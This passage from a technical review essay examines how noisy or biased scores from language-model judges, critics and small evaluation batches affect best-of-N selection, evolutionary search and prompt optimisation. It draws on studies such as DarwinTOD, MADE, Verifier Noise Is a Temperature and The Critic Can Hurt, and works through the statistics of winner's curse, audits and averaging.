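Iyengar also measured how much additional verdicts raise the ceiling, using eight language models as judges. More verdicts help only if they reduce the ratio of wrong answers accepted to right answers accepted. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

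A judge can agree well with people overall and still choose poorly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge pick the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect picks would have made over random ones. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge's scores tied in two thirds of the comparisons between responses. When the judge compared two responses directly instead of scoring each alone, its share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%.

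*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring it against a single one. This is partly because the verified work has to outscore every alternative, so one flawed alternative with a lucky score is enough to beat it.

Best-of-N can still improve results beyond the first few samples. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the gain over a single response on open-ended tasks rose from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 with 40. The judges' highest scores must still have been informative at 40 samples, at least by the standard of the model that graded the results. That grader was GPT-OSS-120B, and one of the two judges was the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so some of the measured gain may come from preferences the two models share.

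### Auditing the winner

Scores on held-out examples can show how much of a winner's gain is real, because luck on those examples is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. Hu and Tang recommend scoring both the starting instruction and the current one on held-out examples, and they tested this on 151 runs that used 16 selection examples.

| Estimate of the gain | Average overstatement | Typical error of one estimate |
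|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Audit on 16 unused examples | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit on 64 unused examples | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Audit on 128 unused examples | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

The audit with 64 examples takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what such a loop uses to score candidates. Another correction shrinks each measured lead using the loop's own estimate of *h*² and needs no extra evaluations. It removed most of the average overstatement, but in individual settings it was still off by up to 8.5 points.

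An audit removes only the error that selection introduced. If a model judge scores the unused examples too, any preference it has for the winner's style will also raise the audit score. And if developers audit several candidates and keep the one with the best result, selection will inflate the winner's score again through the winner's curse.

Even a clean audit is imprecise for a single run. With 64 examples, the typical error is 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused examples.

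## What populations and repeated selection cancel

A population search retests its earlier choices in every generation. If a weak candidate survives because of a lucky score, the search then scores its descendants, which are unlikely to be lucky too. A strong lineage can lose one member to an unlucky score and survive through the others. The search therefore doesn't have to rely on any single score, if the errors on different members of a lineage are independent.

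Descendants inherit a candidate's length, format and style, but not its luck in being judged. So a systematic error tied to one of these properties helps or harms a lineage in every generation. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of good candidates, 30% of ordinary bad ones, and 90% of bad ones that contain a certain trick. In each generation, the accepted candidates refill the population with offspring of the same kind.

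| Generations | Good | Bad, without the trick | Bad, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| 5 | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | under 1% | 55% |
| 20 | 6% | under 1% | 94% |

Repeated selection makes up for the judge's random errors, and after five generations most of the population is good. But each generation multiplies the ratio of trick candidates to good ones by 0.9/0.7, so trick candidates eventually outnumber good ones. Real offspring differ from their parents, which slows both effects.

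### DarwinTOD's averaging argument

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinTOD*, argue that their system filters out wrong critiques in this way. DarwinTOD handles conversations with a practical goal, such as booking a hotel. It keeps a bank of written strategies for several agents, which track what the user wants, choose the next action and write the reply. Each agent criticises the previous agent's output. After a conversation, a model decides whether the strategies involved helped or harmed. The system then rewrites strategies that failed and drops those with the lowest fitness, which is

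(positive verdicts − negative verdicts) / number of uses

plus a bonus for newer strategies.

Zhang and colleagues model each critique as the strategy's true quality plus an error. They are right that, as a strategy gets more use, its average critique approaches its true quality plus a bias term, and the random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of uses. But the bias remains, so this doesn't support their conclusion that the bank will evolve toward better strategies even if some critiques are biased. If one strategy is better than another by 0.1 and the critics favour the worse one by 0.2, more conversations only make the wrong ranking more certain. A further argument, that average fitness rises over the generations, doesn't support the conclusion either, because fitness includes the bias.

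Two features of DarwinTOD also weaken the averaging. It can drop strategies after every conversation, so a good strategy with a few unlucky verdicts may disappear before it has enough verdicts for a reliable average. A rewritten strategy also inherits its parent's record of positive and negative verdicts, and with it some of the parent's luck.

Zhang and colleagues argue for robustness to wrong critiques but don't test it. Their robustness experiments vary the starting strategies and the users' behaviour, not the accuracy of the critiques. Other results show that the critiques helped on average. On MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of annotated conversations, the system scored 117.34 on a combined measure of task success and wording, against 99.03 when the agents didn't criticise each other. When another model checked each critique immediately, the score rose to 120.89. Part of that gain probably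 came from correcting replies on the spot, but the gain also suggests that averaging had not removed all the harm from wrong critiques.

### Evolution with only a model judge

DarwinTOD also learns from whether a conversation succeeded. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether evolution can work when the only fitness score comes from a model judge. Their system, MADE, first has a model split a vague request into yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, the judge decides whether it is a scatter plot, whether it has a title, and so on, rather than whether it is good. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. In the experiments, GPT-4o was the judge. A smaller model wrote four candidates and then, over three rounds, rewrote the better ones using the judge's comments.

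Splitting the request into separate requirements averages out some of the judge's errors. If a judge has a 10% chance of error on each of ten requirements, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the score is about 9 percentage points, compared with 30 for a single yes-or-no verdict. But if the judge misreads a requirement, it will probably misread it for every candidate, and qualities missing from the list of requirements have no effect on fitness.

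| Test | Comparison | Before | After evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software projects), requirements met | Best first-generation candidate | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI, whole tasks solved | Best first-generation candidate | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| InfoBench (complex instructions), hard set, all requirements met | Single answer | 72% | 95% |
| BigGen (reasoning and other abilities), score out of 5 | Single answer | 4.28 | 4.90 |
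| MatPlotBench (charts), score out of 100 | Single answer | 46.2 | 59.9 |

On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the judge that guided the evolution also gave the final scores. MADE used that judge to help choose each output from about ten candidates, so selection alone would probably have raised the scores. The paper doesn't report who or what scored DevAI and InfoBench. The share of DevAI tasks solved in full fell, but the percentages match a drop from two tasks to one out of 55, which is too small to show a real decline. Still, there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more finished projects.

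The chart results also lack a comparison at equal cost. MADE cost about 17 times as much per chart as a single attempt, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with picking the best of many independent attempts.

In the paper's consistency test, the judge scored the same charts repeatedly with a lot of sampling randomness, and about 90% of the variation in scores came from differences between charts. The paper presents this as evidence that the judge is reliable, but a consistent judge can still be wrong, and this one makes little random error for repeated selection to cancel.

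### Scoring again or keeping more candidates

Researchers in evolutionary computation distinguish two ways of reducing random error. Explicit averaging means scoring the same candidate several times and using the mean. Implicit averaging means scoring each candidate once but keeping a large population, so that many candidates share each useful property. Whether the property spreads then depends on all their scores together.

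Suppose candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each scored example adds noise with a variance of 0.05. A search generates a set of candidates and keeps the better-scoring half. The table compares the survivors' average true score with the typical candidate's.

| Candidates | Examples for each | Average true gain of survivors | Chance that survivors are worse than average |
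|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 points | 37% |
| 4 | 400 | 1.2 points | 17% |
| 100 | 16 | 0.5 points | 3% |

The last two rows use the same number of scored examples. Explicit averaging gives a larger gain per generation, while the large population gives a small gain much more dependably. If the search kept only the top two of its 100 candidates, the average gain would rise to 1.6 points, but the survivors would be worse than average about 12% of the time. The dependability therefore comes from keeping many candidates, not just generating them.

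As with panels of judges, neither method removes a bias that all the scores share.

### Tolerating noise by ignoring it

A search with a single incumbent can't average over a population, but it may not need explicit averaging, or even a fresh score for its incumbent at each comparison. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2025), Antipov and Doerr proved that fresh scores make the search much less robust to noise in one simple case.

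The algorithm holds a string of *n* bits. At each step it flips a random bit and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 1101 scores 2. The scoring is noisy because, with probability *q*, the evaluator scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped.

In earlier work, Sudholt had shown that the algorithm tolerates very little noise if it re-scores the incumbent at every comparison. Once the noise rate exceeds the order of log(*n*)/*n*², the running time grows faster than any power of *n*. For 1,000 bits, that is roughly seven errors per million evaluations, up to a constant factor. Antipov and Doerr proved that if the algorithm stores the incumbent's score instead, it finds the best string in an average of at most about

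*n*² × (1 + *q*) / (1 − *q*)²

steps. Without noise this is *n*², and when half of all evaluations are noisy it is 6*n*².

An example shows why. Suppose the incumbent starts with 50 ones, and a change breaks bit 25. Noise hides the damage, so the new string becomes the incumbent with a recorded score of 50, though its true score is 24. If the algorithm keeps that recorded score, it will reject almost any further change until one repairs bit 25, and bits 26 to 50 stay intact in the meantime. If it re-scores the incumbent, it gets 24 and then accepts changes that damage bits 26 to 50, because those bits no longer affect the score. It therefore loses progress.

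The proof covers one scoring rule, one incumbent and purely random noise. A second version lets noise and mutation flip several bits at a time but requires the noise to be weaker than the mutation. Antipov and Doerr expect similar results for other problems but have not proved them. They note that, in earlier proofs, larger populations tended to tolerate more noise than this one-incumbent algorithm.

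The kind of noise probably matters a lot. In this model, a noisy score is always the true score of a slightly different string, so the right change can produce a string whose true score matches an inflated one. A language model judge may give a score higher than any candidate's true score. If a search stored that score, only another inflated score could replace the candidate that received it.

### Noise as a temperature

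At each step, many prompt optimisers re-score the current prompt alongside a new version on a fresh batch of examples and keep whichever scores higher. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) works out how noise affects such a search in the long run.

In physics, a system at a high temperature often moves to worse states, while one at a low temperature rarely does. Noisy comparisons have a similar effect, because the search sometimes accepts a worse version by mistake. Under certain conditions, the share of time the search spends on a version is proportional to

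(share of time without selection) × *e*^(*β* × quality)

where "without selection" means that the model keeps editing and the search accepts every edit. The number *β* is the strength of selection, or the inverse of the temperature. For a batch of *m* examples it is about

*β* = 1.6 × √*m* / *τ*

where *τ* is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two versions' results.

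Quadrupling the number of examples per comparison therefore doubles the strength of selection. Suppose two versions differ by 5 percentage points, unselected editing would reach them equally often, and *τ*² is 0.05. A search with 16 examples per comparison then spends about four times as long on the better version as on the worse one. With 64 examples, it spends about 17 times as long.

The formula also predicts a plateau. A search with fresh scores improves until the bad changes it accepts by mistake balance the good ones, and after that, more steps don't help. A search that starts above the plateau falls to it. The plateau is higher when the judge is less noisy or the proposer writes better versions.

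The mathematics assumes that edits are small or that the noise has a particular shape. It also assumes that unselected edits are reversible, meaning that in the long run they lead from any version to another as often as they lead back. Nobody knows whether edits by language models meet this condition, so Li tested the predictions. Claude models wrote programs that pack items into bins, programs that plan a salesman's route, and prompts for a letter-counting task. For each setting, Li ran the edits without selection, calculated the predicted plateau, and recorded it before starting the search. The noise came from small batches of examples, and there was no model judge.

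| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger batches lead to higher quality | Held in six of seven program settings and both prompt settings |
| On bin packing, search reaches the calculated level | Failed: all 16 results with editing instructions were too low, and seven of eight with rewriting instructions were too high |
| Rewriting reaches the calculated gain, and small edits fall short | Held in two new bin-packing settings |
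| A fitted line predicts the size of that shortfall or excess | Passed in both settings, but failed in one after Li corrected the analysis |
| Slow convergence explains why small edits fall short | Inconclusive for runs from the ordinary start, and rejected for all four groups of runs from a very good program |
| Programs picked by a search lose more quality later than equally good programs found without selection | Inconclusive over the first 50 steps, held over steps 100–150, and held narrowly at 300 |
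| The relation between inheritance and shortfall carries over to prompts | Failed: the direction reversed |
| The fitted line carries over to prompts | Failed in one of two settings |

The formula correctly predicts that larger batches help, as any reasonable theory would, but it poorly predicted the level a search reached. After 150 steps, the search achieved 62–88% of the predicted gain over unselected editing when the model edited existing bin-packing programs, and 109–119% when it wrote new programs.

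A search that made small edits to prompts reached 76% accuracy, while the prediction was 47%. Li later found that small edits made without selection had steadily worsened the prompts. The prediction came from the later, worse prompts, the best of which scored 73%, so it could not have matched the search's result. This explanation for the gap is plausible but untested.

Two equally good programs may have descendants of different quality, which matters for the idea that repeated selection identifies good lineages. Over steps 100–150, Li's runs from programs that a search had selected were 0.0019 below their starting quality, compared with 0.0003 for runs from programs found without selection. Li matched the programs on their full scores, so lucky scores can't explain the difference. But there were only six starting programs of each kind, and leaving out a single one usually made the difference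 at 300 steps too uncertain to rely on.

### Stored scores against fresh ones

Other systems score each candidate once and store the result, so a score inflated by luck stays too high. Li compared the two methods on bin packing in an exploratory run. With one example per score, the final incumbent's stored score was 0.0151 too high, about three times the improvement in true quality from using 64 examples instead of one. With 64 examples, the stored score was 0.0015 too high.

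An inflated record also keeps a search from accepting new versions. In the second half of the runs with one example per score, the searches with stored scores accepted none, while those with fresh scores accepted an average of 7.8. Even so, the two methods produced programs of similar quality for the same number of evaluations.

In Li's simulations, storing scores led to better candidates as well as inflated records. In one simulation, the noise was as large as the natural variation in quality. After 8,192 evaluations, the search with stored scores had reached a true quality 3.5 standard deviations above the unselected average, while the search with fresh scores had levelled off at 1.1. The stored record overstated its candidate's true quality by 3.6 standard deviations. A high record is hard to beat by luck, so the search rejects many bad changes, much as in Antipov and Doerr's proof.

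Li suggests that stored scores lost this advantage in the real run because they came from a different batch of examples than the scores they were compared with. Fresh scoring uses the same batch for both versions, so a hard batch lowers both scores and the comparison is still fair. Using stored scores nearly doubled the noise in each comparison.

A stored score can therefore be a reasonable threshold for accepting changes and still be a bad estimate of the result.

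### Where to spend evaluations

A search with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between trying more candidates and scoring each one more accurately. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) shows how noisy scores can be when each one uses very little compute. The search evolved pipelines in which small models write a program, run it against tests and try to repair it. Each generation had 20 pipelines, and the search ran each one once on 25 problems, so one lucky success raised a pipeline's score by four percentage points. The tests were exact, but the models' answers varied from run to run.

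The best evolved pipeline solved 106 of 164 problems in one full run but averaged 98.2 over five runs. The best hand-built pipeline averaged 94.0, and McAndrews did not consider the difference significant. He concludes that scoring each pipeline only once selects lucky ones, and recommends averaging three to five runs.

The direct evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Three hand-built configurations, which the evolutionary search hadn't selected, also scored 5–7% lower on average than in their single runs. The search also re-scored its two best pipelines on new problems in each generation, which should have revealed some of the luck in their scores.

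An alternative to scoring every candidate more is to score some more than others. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two evolutionary systems to improve agent scaffolds, with 80 proposals per run and 300 questions available for scoring. Their method, EvalAlloc, scores the first ten candidates on all 300 questions. It scores each later candidate on 60, of which 54 are the same for every candidate, and estimates the full score with a statistical model. At the end, it runs a knockout among the candidates, with more questions in each round.

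| Scoring during the search | Knockout at the end | Share of full evaluation cost | Test score, ShinkaEvolve | Test score, AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| None | Yes | 22–23% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Random half of the questions | No | 42–49% | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| All questions | No | 84–99% | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| EvalAlloc | Yes | 44–46% | 70.8 | 72.3 |

These are averages over four sets of questions, with three runs per setting. The last three rows differ little compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that EvalAlloc did about as well as full scoring for half the cost than that it did better. The search seems to work with rough intermediate scores, especially if it checks the finalists more carefully. Without the knockout, EvalAlloc's average on ShinkaEvolve fell from 70.8 to 69.1.

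Sharing questions helps because related candidates tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. If two candidates' results have variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² per question and a covariance of *c*, the variance of the difference between their average scores on *k* shared questions is

(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*c*) / *k*

The covariance term disappears when each candidate answers separate random questions. Suppose two candidates each answer half of the questions correctly, and their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.8. If each answers 60 separate questions, the typical error in the difference between their scores is 9.1 percentage points. Giving both the same 60 questions reduces it to 4.1 points, the same as with 300 separate questions each.

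Luo and colleagues replayed old searches to test how well their method ordered pairs of candidates whose full scores differed by at most three points. It ordered 63% of these pairs correctly with separate random questions, 67% with separate questions chosen because candidates' results on them varied most, and 73% when candidates shared the chosen questions. Both choosing and sharing the questions therefore helped.

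### Evolution against independent attempts

A search can also divide its proposals among more independent runs instead of making each run longer. Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run, and calculated the expected result for every combination of number of runs and run length. The best split depended on the method, the task and the total number of proposals. With about 800 proposals in total on a scheduling task called PRISM, the EvoX method did best with four runs of 196 proposals, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

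The number of runs also changed which method looked best. On Cloudcast, a task about cheap data transfer, EvoX came last of the three with one run and first with 40. Comparing single runs can therefore lead to choosing the wrong method even when the scoring is exact, as it was on both tasks.

All of those runs used evolution, and the study plots independent attempts only as a reference, without drawing conclusions about them. Li compared the two, giving each 300 evaluations on batches of equal size. On bin packing, evolution beat the best of 300 independent attempts at every batch size when the instruction was neutral, but lost at every batch size when the instruction was to write a new program each time. With the second instruction, a new program's quality hardly depended on its parents' quality, so evolution had little to build on.

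On the route-planning task, independent attempts did better than evolution with batches of up to 16 examples, but evolution did better with 64. Edits usually made the program worse. With small batches, the evolutionary search mistakenly accepted many of these bad edits and, on average, ended with a program about as good as its starting program or worse.

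## When a critic steers the search the wrong way

Noisy scores affect which candidates a search keeps, but a critic can also influence which candidates the search tries. If a model proposes a bad candidate, the search scores it, drops it and loses one evaluation. The search doesn't score advice, so bad advice goes straight into the next proposal, and often into later ones too. The search keeps its best candidate so far, so bad advice can't make that candidate worse, but it wastes evaluations that would have found better ones.

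If a critic's bad suggestions all point in different directions, the search wanders much as it would without a critic. A directional error is worse because it repeatedly steers the search away from good candidates.

### A choice among 96 pipelines

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, a November 2026 paper, researchers at Amazon and elsewhere measured this harm in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good way to make predictions from a table of data. Each of the 96 candidate pipelines combined one of eight model types, one of four data transformations and one of three groups of settings. The researchers trained and scored every pipeline in advance, so all searches used the same scores.

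Each search lasted eight rounds. In each round, a language model read the results so far and the list of untried pipelines, gave its assessment and named the next pipeline to try. The search then revealed that pipeline's validation score. After the last round, it returned the best pipeline it had tried. For comparison, a search without a critic tried eight pipelines at random. An ideal selector, which always picked the untried pipeline with the highest validation score, set the upper limit on what a critic could gain.

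The researchers judged the final pipelines by AUC on separate test data. AUC is the chance that a pipeline ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect pipeline scores 1.

When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was the critic, the search ended with a lower score than random search on seven of eight datasets, typically by about 0.03. On the Adult dataset, the critic's search reached 0.68 while random search reached 0.93, a gap of 0.245.

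The critic did this damage with clear, usable replies. When a reply named no available pipeline, the search picked one at random. This happened in none of the 64 rounds on Adult and in 18 of the 64 on Credit-g, where the critic finished 0.006 ahead of random search.

More reasoning reduced the harm but did not reliably remove it. In a repeat of the experiment on the Adult dataset, asking the critic to reason step by step cut the loss from 0.278 to 0.041. With a method that combined five replies per round, the loss was 0.071, although this method did better than a single chain of reasoning on two of the three other datasets.

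The largest losses depend heavily on the set-up. The critic's replies were generated without random sampling, so its eight runs on Adult may have been nearly identical. In separate runs of ten rounds, the same model lost less than 0.005 on each of four datasets, and only 0.0002 on Adult. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. CAAFE, a published system in which a model invents new data columns, lost between 0.030 and 0.090 on three of the eight datasets when the researchers ran it with Llama 3.1 8B, and it never gained more than 0.004.

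### Stronger critics and longer searches

The researchers then tried other critics on six of the datasets. The table compares each critic with random search.

| Critic | Average change in AUC | Worst dataset | Best dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −0.071 | −0.245 | +0.006 |
| Ministral 3 8B (2025) | −0.003 | −0.012 | +0.001 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.008 |
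| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.013 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.002 | −0.001 | +0.006 |

Most of the newer models avoided the very large losses, but larger models were not always better critics. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the much smaller Ministral 3 8B, and a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters lost 0.210 on Adult. The researchers chose these six datasets partly because Llama 3.1 8B had done badly on them, which makes the other critics look better by comparison. The smallest differences may be noise, since the average for random search on the Electricity dataset differed by 0.005 between two sets of runs.

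No critic could have improved the search much in this test. In 30-run averages, even the ideal selector beat random search by less than 0.01 on every dataset, so a critic that only matched random search did almost as well as the ideal selector. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much good advice helps on a task with more room for improvement.

The harm from Llama 3.1 8B also shrank in a larger search, with 250 pipelines and 20 rounds. Its losses on Adult and Electricity vanished, and its loss on a third dataset, JM1, fell from 0.080 to 0.004. The researchers increased the pipelines and rounds together, but the extra rounds are the more likely cause. In another test, they used a simulated critic that always misled the search. When they raised the number of pipelines from 96 to 250 but kept to 16 rounds, the harm grew on all five datasets.

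### Random advice against adversarial advice

A real critic's trajectory doesn't show whether the critic fails because it errs often or because its errors all point the same way. To separate the two causes, the researchers started with a rule that makes good choices and, in each round, swapped its choice for a bad one with probability *p*. They ran each setting 30 times on nine datasets.

When the replacements were random pipelines, the final AUC fell by at most 0.005, even when *p* was 1. When they were the worst pipelines still untried, the loss passed 0.01 only once they made up 60% to 90% of rounds on eight of the nine datasets, and 100% on the ninth. With every round corrupted, the losses ranged from 0.019 to 0.093.

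The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because if every choice is random, the search is just random search. Replacing good advice with random advice therefore loses only the benefit of the good advice, which here was at most about 0.005. On a task where good advice helped more, the loss would be larger, but the search would still do no worse than it would without a critic.

The threshold for adversarial advice is high because the search keeps the best candidate it has found. In these spaces, one to three useful rounds were usually enough to find a pipeline close to the best. If each of the eight rounds independently has a 60% chance of being adversarial, the chance that all eight are wasted is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. If each round has a 90% chance, the chance that all eight are wasted rises to 43%.

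*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports the same contrast in a different setting, where a learner watches an expert before choosing its own actions. At worst, an expert whose mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong actions gave the learner no help, but one who mostly acted as if the world were different made the learner do worse than it would have done alone.

### The effective number of draws

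*The Critic Can Hurt* also gives a simple model of when a critic can help. In a share *q* of rounds, the critic is competent and picks the best of *m* random candidates. In a share *β* of rounds, it is adversarial and picks a candidate that can't beat the incumbent. In the remaining rounds, it picks at random.

Because the search keeps only the best candidate, picking the best of *m* is worth as much as trying all *m*. A competent round therefore counts as *m* random draws, an adversarial round as none, and a random round as one. The expected number of draws per round is

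*qm* + (1 − *q* − *β*) = 1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − *β*

and over *T* rounds the effective number of draws is

*T*(1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − *β*)

Random search gets *T* draws in *T* rounds. Suppose a critic picks the best of three candidates in a quarter of eight rounds and is adversarial in the rest. Each good round adds two draws and each adversarial round removes one, so the search gets 8 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.75) = 6 draws, fewer than the eight it would get without the critic.

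The critic can help only if *q*(*m* − 1) is greater than *β*. Suppose a random candidate beats the incumbent with probability *ε*. The best of *m* candidates then beats it with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most *mε*. A round with the critic therefore improves the incumbent with probability at most *ε*(1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − *β*), which exceeds *ε* only if *q*(*m* − 1) is greater than *β*.

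Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the critic helps. The paper's counterexample has candidates that score either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a critic with *q* = 0.3, *m* = 3 and *β* = 0.3. The condition holds, since 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 is greater than 0.3. A competent round finds a 1 with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and a random round with probability 0.5. The critic's overall chance per round is

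0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4625

while random search has a chance of 0.5. The critic loses because the extra draws are mostly redundant. When half of all candidates are good, the best of three is not three times as likely to be good as a single one.

If only 1% of candidates were good, a search guided by the same critic would find one with probability 0.0129 per round, compared with 0.01 for random search. Advice therefore helps most when good candidates are rare. In the 96-pipeline spaces, good candidates were common enough that eight random picks came close to the best, which made it hard for any critic to help.

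The model also assumes that the critic's good and bad rounds are independent, and a directional error violates that assumption. Take a critic that wastes half of its rounds on average and picks at random in the others. If each round is wasted independently, the chance of wasting all eight, so that the search fails completely, is 0.4%. If a directional error instead makes the critic waste every round on half of the datasets, the chance is 50%. The expected number of draws is four in both cases. Using the second critic on more datasets would give a more precise estimate of the average harm but would not improve the search on any of them.

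The researchers didn't estimate *q*, *m* and *β* for real critics, but they found signs of a directional error. Llama 3.1 8B rarely chose the types of model that did best on these datasets, and its choices were much further from the ideal selector's than Claude Haiku 4.5's were. In one run on Adult, Llama found a strong pipeline in the first round, with a validation AUC of 0.930, and kept praising that type of model. Its later picks were all worse, and the last scored 0.651. The run lost almost nothing because the loop kept the first pipeline, but seven of its eight evaluations were wasted.

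The researchers suspect that a critic does harm when its assumptions about what usually works don't fit the task. With the same 8B critic, results were close to those of random search on credit scoring and text classification, and slightly better on choosing a forecasting method (by 0.001) and document retrieval (by 0.007). The paper exaggerates the difference between tasks by comparing these results with its worst one, a loss of 0.245 on Adult. It also doesn't test the explanation directly, as it could have by hiding the names of the pipelines.

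### Parallel search under bad advice

A search that tries several candidates in each round should depend less on any one piece of advice. The researchers tested this by adding a simulated adversarial critic to four kinds of search on 12 datasets. They counted a dataset as harmed if the search's final AUC was more than 0.002 lower with the critic than without it.

| Search design | Average change in AUC | Datasets harmed |
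|---|---|---|
| Sequential | −0.0183 | 9 of 12 |
| Several agents sharing results | −0.0095 | 9 of 12 |
| Tree search | −0.0080 | 9 of 12 |
| Parallel | −0.0004 | 1 of 12 |

The parallel search expands several candidates at once and keeps the best, so one misleading pick takes up only part of a round. This helps only if the other candidates don't follow the same advice. If a real model read one mistaken critique and then wrote every candidate in the round, the critique could mislead all of them.

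Related evidence comes from much stronger models, although these agents followed their own earlier reasoning instead of a separate critic. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 agents work on 13 research and engineering problems for hours or days. On one problem, eight runs of the same agent ended with scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and each run mostly kept refining similar ideas.

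Their remedy was to split a run into four branches at set times. Each branch kept the files produced so far but started with an empty conversation, and the run continued from the best branch. On a scale from 0 to 1, this scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs, all with the same computing budget. On the 11 shorter problems, clearing the conversation alone raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The gain from clearing the conversation suggests that the agents' earlier reasoning had been hurting their results. *AgentDiscover* (2026) also reports that resetting an agent's context made it more likely to escape a stalled search.

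But keeping many candidates isn't always the best use of a budget. In *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, Yang and Cao (2026) compared four search designs on 12 programming tasks, giving each the same model and 500 evaluations. No design was the most efficient on every task. Evolutionary search did best where edits often crashed the program. Beam search, which concentrates on the most promising candidates, reached good results sooner on several other tasks.

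### Ignoring the critic after a poor step

A search can also use its own scores to decide when to follow the critic's advice. *The Critic Can Hurt* tests a gate that compares the score of the pipeline the critic suggested with the incumbent's. If the score is close enough, the critic chooses the next pipeline too. If it is well below, the search discards the new critique and picks the next pipeline at random.

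In one comparison on six datasets, the critic without a gate ended 0.0054 below random search on average. A simple gate, which ignored the critic after any step that didn't improve on the best result so far, ended 0.0005 above random search. A trained detector of harmful steps ended 0.0002 below it, although the detector had recognised such steps almost perfectly in a separate test.

The gate can't recover evaluations that the critic has already wasted, and *The Critic Can Hurt* doesn't guarantee that the gate will match random search on every dataset. The gate may also ignore good critics. Once a search has found a strong candidate, nearly every new one scores lower, including sensible ones, so a strict gate picks mostly at random. This does little harm where random search already comes close to the best possible result, but where good candidates are rare, it could lose most of the critic's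 benefit.

Other gates filter suggestions before they are evaluated. *LLINBO* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. The statistical model also estimates how promising each of the language model's suggestions is, with a bonus for uncertainty. If a suggestion's estimate falls too far below that of the best alternative, the search tries the alternative instead. The rule can be more lenient early on, when there are few scores.

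Scores can correct bad advice even without such a rule. *HapBO* (2026) gave several optimisers a description that pointed to the worst known settings for each task. The paper's own method did worse at first, but its results then moved closer to those of methods that had received no advice. All but one of the competing methods recovered less well.

*Under the Influence* (2026) addresses advisers who argue persuasively for bad actions, which can mislead even models that reason well. Its solution is to hide the argument from the model that acts. Separate queries extract the recommended action, estimate the value of the situation it would lead to, and find out what the model would do without the advice. A statistical rule then combines the answers and updates an estimate of the adviser's intentions.

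### Interrupting an agent at work

A search that keeps its best candidate can always return to it, but an agent in the middle of a single task usually has nothing to return to, so bad advice can make the whole task fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an agent was about to fail. Given a failing case and a successful one, the critic rated the failing one as riskier 94% of the time. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

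On questions that require several facts, the best of four versions of this intervention left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at 70.3%. For MiniMax-M2.1, even the best version lowered the rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. On household tasks in a simulator, where agents nearly always failed, intervening raised Qwen3 8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Whether a critic helps depends on how often the agent succeeds without it, as with breakages and repairs in revised drafts. In a pilot on 50 household tasks, the critic turned about 12% of the agent's failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures. The critic would therefore help only if the agent alone failed on more than 82% of tasks, and it failed on 89%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment, although their calculation adds little to a comparison of the pilot's success rates with and without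 the critic.

### Tests with newer models

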